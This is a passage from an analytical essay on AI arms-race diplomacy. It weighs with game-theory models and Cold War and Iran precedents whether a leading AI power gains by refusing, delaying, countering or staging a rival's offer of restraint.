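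A trailing rival may try sabotage even if it is unlikely to work, so the objection does not show that the rival would refrain from attacking. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence but still think a race for superintelligence could set off confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Deterrence also requires some cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that MAIM's proponents want the rivals to communicate, verify each other's claims and observe each other's progress. A leader that refuses to talk at all therefore makes deterrence, an alternative to a treaty, harder too.

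### Lost advocates and lost trust

An official in the trailing rival's government who proposes restraint takes a political risk. If the leader refuses, colleagues who wanted to race can say they were right. The official may lose influence, and the next offer may never reach the leader.

Refusing an offer can leave the leader worse off by weakening advocates of cooperation in the rival's government, but only if that government is really divided and its officials care how the leader answers. A government that made the offer for publicity has no such advocates to lose. Even sincere advocates may survive a refusal. Gorbachev, for example, made larger concessions after the United States declined to join his nuclear test moratorium.

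A refusal can also persuade the laggard that the leader would never accept any limit. This could be dangerous because doubts about a rival can prevent both sides from stopping. *Racing to Ruin* shows how this happens, but its main model has two identical firms, so it has no result about a leader and a laggard.

In this model, each firm advances until it decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. Its rival notices only after a delay. When racing is dangerous enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. But each thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that will keep going whatever happens.

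Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each period of racing brings a 63 percent chance of disaster. With an average delay of two periods before a firm notices that its rival has stopped, their formulas give these results:

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once or never stop |
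| Above about 17% | Two rational firms probably stop |

If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. The thresholds are low because racing is very dangerous in the example. If racing were less dangerous, the firms would need more trust.

Faster monitoring does not always make up for low trust. When each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, they can still agree to stop together if the average monitoring delay is 2.5 periods. If the delay falls to one period, they no longer can, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping together becomes possible again only when the delay is below about 0.6 periods.

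One refusal will not usually make a leader look incapable of restraint, particularly if it explains which terms it would accept. But a leader that rejects every proposal without explanation increasingly looks like a government that will never stop racing, and the trailing rival may then reject the leader's own later offers for that reason.

### Losing a source of information

The leader can learn things from talks that it could not easily learn otherwise. When the United States and the Soviet Union began the SALT talks in 1969, the Americans discovered that Soviet military officers did not want them to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilian diplomats. They learned something from this about who controlled information in Moscow, and therefore about who could negotiate arms limits.

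The value of such information depends on whether it could change the leader's decision. In the earlier inspection example, the leader's estimate that the rival was sincere rose from 30 to 72 percent if the rival accepted inspection and fell to 16 percent if it refused. With the trust game's payoffs, a leader that refuses to explore the offer will race, with an expected payoff of 2.3. A leader that first asks for inspection will stop if the rival accepts and race if it refuses, which raises the expected payoff to about 2.4.

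The leader gains little by asking, because only a quarter of rivals would accept inspection. It gains nothing if it would race whatever the answer, and talks would do harm if it slowed its own work while it waited. But a leader whose decision depends on the rival's sincerity should be reluctant to refuse an offer without asking anything.

### A ban on multiple warheads

In the late 1960s the United States developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and aim them at separate targets. It wanted them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. But MIRVs also made a surprise attack more tempting, because one missile could destroy several of the enemy's missiles in their silos.

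The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent. This gave the two governments a chance to ban the weapon before either had deployed it. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging President Nixon to propose that both sides suspend further deployment of strategic weapons.

That month the American delegation to SALT proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspection. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, without on-site inspection or limits on testing.

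Each proposal suited the country that made it. The Americans had already done much of their testing, so a test ban would have left them with knowledge that the Soviet Union could not get. They could also expect Moscow to reject inspectors, as it had for years. The Soviet terms would have stopped the United States from deploying a weapon that was nearly ready, while letting Soviet engineers test their own until they caught up. Once it had a working design, Moscow could have left the agreement.

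A leader that has just finished training a powerful model might prefer a ban on training, while its trailing rival might prefer a ban on deployment, which would leave it free to train. Each could sincerely call its proposal a limit on dangerous AI.

A compromise was at least conceivable. American radars, ships and aircraft could watch Soviet missile tests from a distance, and no military would have much confidence in a MIRV it had never tested. Supporters of a ban therefore argued that testing could be banned without inspectors on Soviet soil. But a test ban would have preserved the American head start, which gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse.

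The two sides never agreed to ban MIRVs. The United States deployed its first missiles with MIRVs in June 1970, while the talks continued in Vienna, and by August it had dropped the ban from its proposals. SALT I, signed in May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. A separate treaty signed the same day tightly restricted missile defenses, which removed much of the original reason for MIRVs.

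The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975, about five years behind the United States. Its larger missiles could carry more warheads, up to ten on the SS-18 compared with three on the American Minuteman III. By the late 1970s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union could use MIRVs, once an American advantage, to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike.

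In December 1974, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. His regret is evidence that the American government gave too little thought to what would happen once its rival caught up, but it is weaker evidence that a ban was available.

The United States also had a reasonable case for refusing the Soviet terms. The Soviet Union was building new missiles quickly, and MIRVs let the United States add warheads without building more missiles. If it had accepted a ban that let the Soviets keep testing, it would have given up this advantage for a promise that was hard to check. If the United States made a mistake, it was dropping the subject instead of looking for terms neither side had yet proposed.

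### Iran's offers of 2003 and 2005

In the spring of 2003 Iran was in a weak position. American forces had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq, and many people in Washington and Tehran wondered whether Iran would be next. International inspectors had recently visited the uranium enrichment plant that Iran had built in secret at Natanz.

In May the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, sent Washington a document that proposed wide-ranging talks. Switzerland represented American interests in Iran because the United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations. The document offered full openness about Iran's nuclear program, an end to material support for Palestinian militant groups, and pressure on Hezbollah to become a purely political organization. In return Iran wanted an end to sanctions, respect for its security interests, and access to peaceful nuclear technology.

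The Bush administration did not take up the offer. That month it also broke off separate talks with Iranian diplomats in Geneva, after bombings in Saudi Arabia that it linked to al-Qaeda members in Iran.

People still dispute whether the document represented the Iranian government's position. Supporters of the offer cite Guldimann's report that an Iranian diplomat told him the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, agreed with most of it. But the document was unsigned, and Guldimann had helped to prepare it. Richard Armitage, then the US deputy secretary of state, later said that American officials could not tell which parts came from the Iranians and which from Guldimann.

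That uncertainty was a good reason not to accept the document as it stood, but it did not justify leaving it unanswered. Asking through another channel might have shown whether Khamenei endorsed it, and a denial from Tehran would have done the United States very little harm.

In March 2005 Iran made a more formal proposal to Britain, France and Germany. It offered to enrich uranium only to a low level, turn the product into reactor fuel and allow continuous monitoring by international inspectors. In an early stage, it would install 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Europeans, with American support, wanted Iran to give up enrichment altogether, and the talks failed that summer.

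The number of centrifuges rose a great deal before the two sides finally reached an agreement.

| Date | Centrifuges |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2003 | About 160 installed |
| March 2005 proposal | 3,000 in an early stage |
| 2015, before the nuclear deal | About 19,000 installed |
| Limit under the 2015 deal | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium |

Iran's 2005 proposal was less restrictive than it looks if we compare only its initial number of centrifuges with the 2015 deal. The United States and its partners accepted more working centrifuges in 2015 than Iran had proposed for the early stage, which makes the refusals look like serious mistakes. But Iran had intended to expand beyond 3,000 centrifuges, whereas the 2015 deal held the number down for ten years and added strict limits on enriched uranium.

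Events after the refusals also fit several of the ways refusal can do harm. Hassan Rouhani led Iran's negotiations from 2003 to 2005 and agreed to suspend enrichment during them. Critics at home said he had conceded too much. He left the post after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president in August 2005, and Iran resumed enrichment early the next year. In February 2006, after the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, Iran ended its voluntary compliance with an agreement that had given the agency's inspectors wider access.

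The refusals cannot explain all of this. Iranians had domestic reasons for electing Ahmadinejad, including anger about corruption and the economy. The advocates of compromise also lost their influence only temporarily, since Rouhani returned to government as president in 2013 and negotiated the later deal.

Pressure also achieved something without a comprehensive deal. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in autumn 2003, a few months after Washington ignored the Swiss document. That finding makes it harder to claim that refusal led directly to a worse outcome, but it also suggests that Iran may have been readier to compromise in 2003 than many Americans believed.

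### The deal that nobody made

Nobody can observe how a MIRV ban would have worked, or what Iran would have done after a deal in 2003. Critics of the two refusals compare what happened with an outcome they have to imagine, and so do defenders, who assume that the Soviet Union would have cheated or that Iran would have used a deal to buy time.

A critic of the leader's refusal has to show that the trailing side would have signed acceptable terms and then kept them. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union could have agreed to ban MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target), and a 60 percent chance that an agreed ban would have held. The chance of a lasting ban was then only 30 percent. The attempt could still have been worthwhile if a lasting ban was valuable and a failed one did little damage, but the critic can't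 infer how likely success was from the later growth in Soviet warheads.

Hindsight also affects which cases people remember. They tend to judge a refusal by whether the rival later caught up, which the leader could not have known in advance. The two cases were chosen because the rivals advanced, and in other cases refusal brought better terms, so neither case can show how often refusing is a mistake.

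Documents from the trailing rival's government can reduce the uncertainty by showing what its leaders were prepared to accept, but some will remain because a government may not decide how far it will go until it receives a serious reply. Historians of the 1955 Soviet disarmament proposal face the same problem.

Before refusing an offer, the leader's officials could make their reasoning easier to check by writing down how large they expect the lead to be in six and twelve months, what risks they expect the rival to take, and what terms they expect to get later. If the lead then shrinks faster than they forecast, they will know that one of their reasons for refusing was wrong, even though they will never know whether the rival would have kept the deal.

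## When holding out brings better terms

A leader that turns down an offer sometimes gets a better one. Refusing is most likely to work if the lead is growing, if delay hurts the laggard more than the leader, and if little is likely to go wrong in the meantime. A leader with all three advantages can probably get better terms than the laggard first proposes.

### Patience as bargaining power

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how impatience affects a bargain. In his model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide something that loses value for both of them with every round of delay. Let a be the fraction of the value that the leader keeps from one round to the next, and b the fraction that the laggard keeps. If the leader proposes first, its share is

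(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

In the earlier example, a race would destroy 20 points that the two sides could divide by making a deal. If both lose 5 percent of the value each round, the leader gets 51 percent of those points. The leader's share rises to 78 percent if only the laggard's loss increases to 15 percent a round, and falls to 26 percent if only the leader's does.

In this model, both sides know how much delay would hurt each of them, so the first proposal is one the other will accept and neither side actually waits. The patient side gets better terms just because it could hold out. A leader has to refuse and wait only if the laggard doubts its patience, or if time will change what each side can expect from a race.

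Delay may well hurt China. Its AI labs, particularly the start-ups, are short of advanced chips and capital, according to Chan, an expert on Chinese technology who has testified to a US House committee. But it is unclear whether the American lead is growing. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power halves relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027. Yet the British institute's estimate of the gap in hacking ability has shrunk over the past year.

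### A deal now or a better one in a year

The deal in that example gives the leader 70 and the laggard 30. Suppose the leader waits a year and its lead grows, so that a race is now worth 70 to it and 10 to the laggard. Splitting the remaining 20 evenly gives the leader 80. If the lead shrinks instead, the leader gets 55, as in the case of the refused deal above. Let g be the chance that the lead grows and d the chance of a disaster during the year that leaves both sides with nothing. Waiting is then worth

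(1 − d) × (80g + 55(1 − g))

The leader should wait only if this is more than 70.

| Chance of disaster during the year | How likely the lead must be to grow |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 10% | 91% |
| More than 12.5% | Waiting never pays |

A leader that expects its lead to grow can therefore still lose by waiting. The table also assumes that the laggard will be willing to make a deal a year from now. If the chance of that is only 50 percent, and the two sides race if there is no deal, waiting is worthwhile only if the lead is at least 80 percent likely to grow, even with no risk of disaster. With a 5 percent risk of disaster, that threshold rises to 95 percent.

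The laggard can make the same calculation. If both sides are certain that the lead will grow, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent, waiting is worth 72 to the leader and 18 to the laggard. Both would do better with a deal today that gives the leader between 72 and 82. The leader therefore has good reason to ask for more than 70, but its growing lead is a reason to wait only if the laggard refuses to believe that it is falling behind.

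### Widening the lead first

In the discussion so far, the lead has changed on its own. A leader could also widen it on purpose before negotiating, for instance by keeping advanced chips from its rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument most clearly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a safety treaty between two states in a close race would be extremely unstable. If a few months' lead in superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, each side will be tempted to abandon the treaty and race ahead, and will fear that the other is about to. He contrasts this with the nuclear cuts of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more.

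Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies should build a healthy lead, perhaps two years. They could then "cash in" part of it if necessary, for example by slowing down for six months to make their systems safer. A two-month lead would not leave them enough time to do this. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He argues that China would agree because it would know that it could not win.

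Amodei argued for chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would have two AI powers, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China did not get them, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time, and might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI. He thought smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips but would find it hard to move millions.

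That essay does not discuss negotiating from the lead. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. He was skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, and could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop building powerful AI.

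A leader can use its lead as a buffer, which gives it time to take precautions, or to negotiate a deal later. Using the buffer doesn't require the rival to consent, trust the leader or keep a promise. But the precautions cover only the leader's own systems and last only as long as the lead does.

By May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, was also calling a US lead of 12 to 24 months a prerequisite for getting favorable terms from authoritarian states. It thought safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. It argued that the United States could lock in such a lead by closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic has an interest in these measures because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

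### Where the two authors stand now

Amodei has moved toward negotiation while still supporting chip controls. In his September essay, he asked the industry to slow down, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On December 6 he wrote that the American industry should not pause unless the pause was global and included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*). He thought a global pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two.

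In January he saw no way to persuade China to stop. He now wants to try, without first waiting for a 12-month lead, but he still thinks a slowdown without a deal is more realistic. In that scenario, democracies constrain China with security and export measures, while China limits its own AI because the technology could threaten the Communist Party.

Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, describes Aschenbrenner's $1.5 billion hedge fund and his influence in Washington, but neither shows whether he would still hold back an offer until the United States had clearly won. The American government has not followed his plan. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 most of his technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track, but most of his political prescriptions had not been carried out.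 No coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and export controls had loosened.

### Would the leader still want a deal?

A leader that has widened its lead may no longer want the deal it was supposed to negotiate. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning will often pause even if the laggard races. This supports the idea of a buffer, but it also means such a leader needs a deal less. The Chinese observers whom Geopolitechs describes think the United States already behaves this way.

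The leader may also demand more in return for cooperating. Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join, and ideally all eventually would, if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards for civil liberties. China's government would probably find those standards much harder to accept than a limit on training runs, since it would have to change how it rules. A leader that wants both the limit and the safeguards may have to choose which matters more.

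Aschenbrenner's own precedent is a reason to doubt that a lead will bring the main rival to terms. He argues that American leadership produced the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. That bargain worked with many countries that had no bomb, but not with the main rival. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the American lead was at its widest. By the time the two countries negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons.

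Waiting until victory is clear also makes the leader's promises harder to trust, because the rival could then do nothing if the leader broke them. The rival has more reason to trust an agreement made earlier, while it can still retaliate by racing. But Aschenbrenner argues that once the leader's victory is clear, the rival will have no choice.

### How a frightened laggard might respond

The laggard could also resort to sabotage, as Aschenbrenner recognizes. He expects states to have a strong incentive to disable a rival's data centers before the rival pulls irreversibly ahead, and his late offer is partly meant to prevent a last attempt at this. But the leader has to make the offer after its victory is clear and before the laggard attacks. There may be no such interval, because the laggard could decide that it is about to lose before the leader is sure of winning.

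*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reverses the roles in a fictional scenario. The United States falls behind China, demands a moratorium on Chinese AI development, and prepares a preemptive nuclear strike if China does not comply quickly. The story doesn't prove what either government would do, but it is a useful check for American readers who expect China to accept defeat calmly.

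The decision to wait should account for this fear. If the lead is certain to grow and the chance of disaster is 5 percent, waiting is worth 76, more than a deal worth 70. But if the leader's efforts to widen the lead raise the chance of disaster by another 8 points, through sabotage or war, waiting is worth 69.6, slightly less than the deal. A leader can also frighten its rival without gaining much ground. Beijing's reply to Amodei's September essay suggests how a request to slow down sounds to a rival when it comes with a call to cut off the rival's chips.

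Chip controls may not widen the lead either. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei's reply to this kind of argument was that DeepSeek's savings were in line with the usual fall in costs and that American labs would soon copy them. Anthropic adds that finding such savings takes a lot of computing power. The record partly supports both sides. Chinese executives complain about the shortage of chips, but their models are only months behind after four years of controls. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling, rented data centers abroad and copying from American models, so its plan depends on closing loopholes that Washington has so far left open.

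The value of a wider lead also depends on how AI develops. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* ties the case for tight controls to whether AI is accelerating toward superintelligence or about to level off. If it levels off, the trailing power will have time to catch up, and the leader may have given up a deal for an advantage that was going to disappear.

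### Reykjavik

The best-known case of a leader holding out and getting a better offer is Reagan's meeting with Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12, 1986. Gorbachev proposed halving both countries' long-range nuclear weapons and removing their medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's program to develop defenses, including some based in space, against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had missile defenses around Moscow and was researching lasers, but it was behind the United States in the computers and sensors that a system like SDI would need.

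Gorbachev offered all this as a single package. For ten years, both sides would have to stay in the 1972 treaty restricting missile defenses and test space-based defenses only in laboratories. By the second afternoon the two leaders were discussing eliminating all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not limit testing to laboratories, and they left without an agreement.

On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would sign a separate agreement on medium-range missiles, with no limits on SDI. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December. The treaty was also better for the United States because neither side kept any medium-range warheads, whereas under the Reykjavik terms each would have kept 100 outside Europe.

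Admirers of Reagan's firmness think this episode shows that refusal works. Margaret Thatcher, who was British prime minister at the time, later called his decision to pursue SDI the most important of his presidency. Conditions certainly favored waiting. The Soviet economy was failing, so delay hurt Moscow more than Washington, and the United States was pulling ahead in the relevant technology.

The other view is that Moscow dropped its demand because it had stopped worrying about SDI. Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, had argued since 1983 that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defense with decoys and extra missiles at a small fraction of its cost. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December 1986, told a forum in Moscow two months later that such a defense would be a "Maginot line in space".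 He urged the government to stop making arms cuts depend on limits to SDI. Gorbachev did so two weeks later, at least for medium-range missiles.

Neither the scientists' advice nor Reagan's refusal explains by itself why Gorbachev changed course in February 1987. Velikhov's group had reached its conclusion three years before Reykjavik, yet Gorbachev still demanded limits on SDI there. Reagan's refusal helps explain the timing, because it showed Gorbachev that the demand would get him nothing. But the Soviet government would hardly have given up a whole class of missiles while SDI continued if it had thought the program would soon make its missiles useless. Reagan's firmness probably worked because the Soviets had come to care less about limiting SDI.

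The concession was also smaller than it looked. In the fall of 1985, Moscow had hinted that it might accept a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. Gorbachev hardened this position at Reykjavik by tying the missiles to SDI, then largely reversed this in February 1987. A leading power will overestimate what it gained by refusing if it measures from its trailing rival's toughest demand.

Reagan's refusal also delayed arms cuts, because the Soviet Union kept making cuts in long-range weapons conditional on limits to SDI until September 1989. The two countries signed the START treaty only in July 1991, almost five years after Reykjavik, and it cut their long-range warheads by well under half. Whether Reagan could have had the deeper cuts discussed at Reykjavik without giving up much depends on how far ten years in the laboratory would have set SDI back. His advisers feared that Congress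 would stop funding it. But a panel of the American Physical Society concluded in April 1987 that scientists would need at least a decade of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work, and the United States never deployed a defense in space. No nuclear war broke out during the delay, but that doesn't show the delay was safe, because the superpowers could have run a serious risk each year and been lucky.

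## How to answer: counter-offers, partial acceptance and small steps

Reagan refused Gorbachev's package at Reykjavik, then signed a treaty on one part of it fourteen months later. A leading AI power doesn't always have to wait that long. It can respond to an offer by accepting the part it likes, proposing different terms, or agreeing to a small step and watching what the rival does.

### A rule for accepting a step

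Whether a step is worth taking depends on the chance that the laggard will comply (p), what the leader gains if it does (G) and what the leader loses if it cheats (L). The leader should measure G and L against the no-deal outcome and accept if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Suppose the leader thinks the laggard is 30 percent likely to comply (p) and would gain 10 if it did (G). If the leader would lose 8 if the laggard cheated, its expected gain is 3 and its expected loss is 5.6, so it should refuse. If a safer step would reduce the loss from cheating to 3, the expected loss falls to 2.1 and the leader should accept, even though it trusts the laggard no more than before. The leader would need to think the laggard at least 44 percent likely to comply before taking the riskier step, but only 23 percent likely before taking the safer one.

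A laggard can be more likely to comply with a deal than to be sincere about it, because even an insincere laggard may comply if inspectors would probably catch it cheating. If the leader's refusal would push the laggard to cut corners on safety, the leader also has more to gain from a deal and less to lose from trying one.

### Counter-offers

A laggard fills its first offer with terms it already likes, so the leader learns little when the laggard stands by them. The leader can learn more from the response to a counter-offer, because the laggard did not choose those terms. If the leader asks for inspection, as in the earlier example, its estimate of the chance that the laggard will comply might rise from 30 to 72 percent if the laggard agrees, or fall to 16 percent if it refuses. A step with a possible loss of 8 then passes easily after agreement (an expected gain of 7.2 against an expected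 loss of 2.2) and clearly fails after refusal (1.6 against 6.7).

The leader can also remove a clause that favors only the laggard. If the laggard proposes capping both sides at the leader's level, for example, the leader can propose freezing both where they are. A laggard that mainly fears an accident should still be interested, because a freeze also stops its own models from becoming more dangerous, but one that wanted time to catch up would lose its reason for the offer.

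The best counter-offer depends on which motive the leader suspects. A rival that expects to fall further behind would gladly accept a freeze, so its agreement would reveal little about its interest in safety. In that case the leader could propose something that does not lock in the current gap, such as safety tests that every new model on either side has to pass.

Counter-offers can also be made for show. Gorbachev told Reagan about his test moratorium in a letter on July 28, 1985, and announced it publicly the next day. American officials responded by inviting Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) reports that they rushed to publish the invitation before Gorbachev spoke, to counter what they called "the Soviet ploy". The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction. The United States conducted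 more than 20 tests during the 19 months of the Soviet moratorium.

The invitation still led the two countries to visit each other's test sites in January 1988 and carry out a joint verification experiment later that year. In 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited nuclear explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped by reviving the subject, and they advise governments to discuss such steps privately before announcing them. In 1985, each side had reason to suspect a publicity stunt because the other announced its proposal almost as soon as it had sent it.

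### Splitting a deal into stages

Suppose the leader would gain 10 from a whole deal if the laggard kept to it and lose 8 if the laggard cheated. If the deal is split into four equal stages, each stage offers a gain of 2.5 and a possible loss of 2. With p at 30 percent, a single stage has an expected gain of 0.75 and an expected loss of 1.4. It still fails the rule because splitting the deal has not changed the ratio of gain to loss.

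Splitting the deal into stages helps only if the leader can stop before it has lost much. If the laggard cheats in the first stage, the leader loses 2 and ends the deal. If the laggard complies throughout, the leader gains 10. With a 30% chance of compliance, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 1.4, so the leader should begin.

| How the deal works | Loss before the leader can stop | Expected loss, against an expected gain of 3 |
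| --- | --- | --- |
| No stages | 8 | 5.6 |
| Four equal stages, with cheating found in the first | 2 | 1.4 |
| Four equal stages, with cheating found only after the third | 6 | 4.2 |
| A first stage that hands over most of what the laggard wants | 7 | 4.9 |

Each stage should last at least as long as inspectors need to detect cheating. Anything the leader cannot take back, such as advanced chips or a description of its training methods, should come late or not at all.

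Putting the most valuable items last creates another problem, because a laggard that plans to cheat can behave well until then. Suppose the laggard gives up almost nothing in the early stages, and the last stage holds 8 of the 10 points of gain and 7 of the 8 points of possible loss. Every laggard will complete the early stages, so the leader will reach the last one still thinking that the chance of compliance is 30 percent. Its expected gain is then 2.4 and its expected loss is 4.9, so it should stop. To learn anything before the last stage, the leader needs early stages that a cheat would lose a lot by honoring, much like the preliminary round in Kydd's model.

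A known end date also weakens a deal. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon 2010) explains that the threat to stop cooperating works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma only if the players do not know when the game will end. If both sides know which stage is last, neither has future cooperation to lose by cheating in it. Each may then cheat one stage earlier to get in first. A pause as long as the one in Plan A would face this danger if the two governments fixed its end date. They could instead renew it at regular intervals, or keep exchanging something valuable for as long as it lasts.

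### Osgood's small steps

A leader can also take the first step without an agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a conciliatory step, invites its rival to respond in kind, and then carries out the step on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. The announcement makes it harder for the rival to mistake the step for a budget cut or an accident.

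*Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) says that each step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the government's security, but large and clear enough to show the rival that something has changed. If the rival answers with a comparable step, the government takes a larger one; if not, the government can reverse course with little loss. In terms of the decision rule, Osgood kept L low so that a government could start even when p was low.

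Osgood called for more patience than tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament of 15 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won. A more forgiving version, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have beaten tit-for-tat if anyone had entered it. But in a second tournament, with 63 strategies, the forgiving version finished 24th, while tit-for-tat won again. How well forgiveness works therefore depends on the opponent, and a leader that keeps taking unanswered steps could encourage a rival to exploit it.

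Protecting the leader can also conflict with persuading the rival. Bidgood and Revill conclude from three cases that rivals are more likely to respond to steps that demand a sacrifice and are hard to reverse, whereas Osgood wanted steps that a government could undo. Some AI measures avoid this conflict. For example, a leader cannot take back a published method for checking how much computing power a training run used, but it loses little if the rival gives nothing in return, because the method does not make models stronger.

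### The test ban of 1963

The best-known test of Osgood's approach began on June 10, 1963, when President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, gave a speech at American University. He called for a new attitude toward the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too.

The Soviet government printed Kennedy's speech in full in *Izvestia* and *Pravda*, which had 10 million readers between them, and stopped jamming Voice of America's broadcast of it, according to The Diplomat (2014). The day after the speech, the Soviet government dropped its objection to an initiative the United States favored. Khrushchev then matched Kennedy's step with one of his own. On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow.

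Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in late July, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on August 5. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In the following months, both superpowers announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. Russia Matters notes that they did not negotiate any of these cuts in detail.

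The speech may have caused less of this sequence than it seems, although the sequence fits Osgood's plan well. Kennedy announced in the speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to test-ban talks in Moscow. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier. The United States also gave up little by halting atmospheric tests, because it had finished a long series of them in November 1962. The speech probably made a treaty easier to reach, but both sides already wanted one.

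The United States and the Soviet Union might not have reached the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty if they had held out for a complete ban. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, so each side could monitor it from outside the other's territory.

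That choice had drawbacks. Both countries went on testing underground, and The New York Review of Books (1970) described the treaty as a success in appearance, pointing out that talks on limiting strategic weapons could have begun seven years earlier. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, but this also removed the public's most visible reason to demand further limits. A deal that stopped only the most alarming uses of AI might likewise make it harder to find support for limits on training.

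The exchange of concessions slowed in the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed West German objections, the approaching American election and the Kennedy administration's worry that public hopes were too high. The Belfer Center adds that Etzioni overlooked further steps under President Johnson. A leading power may therefore have to manage allies and voters who object to the policy because it is working.

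The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1963, so it was harder for Moscow to see Kennedy's step as weakness. Gorbachev's moratorium came from a weaker position and met more suspicion. More than two decades later, American officials also still remembered that Khrushchev had abruptly ended his own 1958 moratorium after three years, and they were determined not to be fooled again.

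Small steps cannot overcome a rival's basic unwillingness to make a deal. They failed to do so in the 1955 talks, which Evangelista uses to test both tit-for-tat and GRIT.

### Do rivals reciprocate?

One treaty cannot show how rivals usually respond to concessions. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman 1990) looks for a pattern in relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. It uses data sets that score reported events between countries by how cooperative or hostile they were, and measures how much each country's behavior depended on its own past behavior and on what the other two had done.

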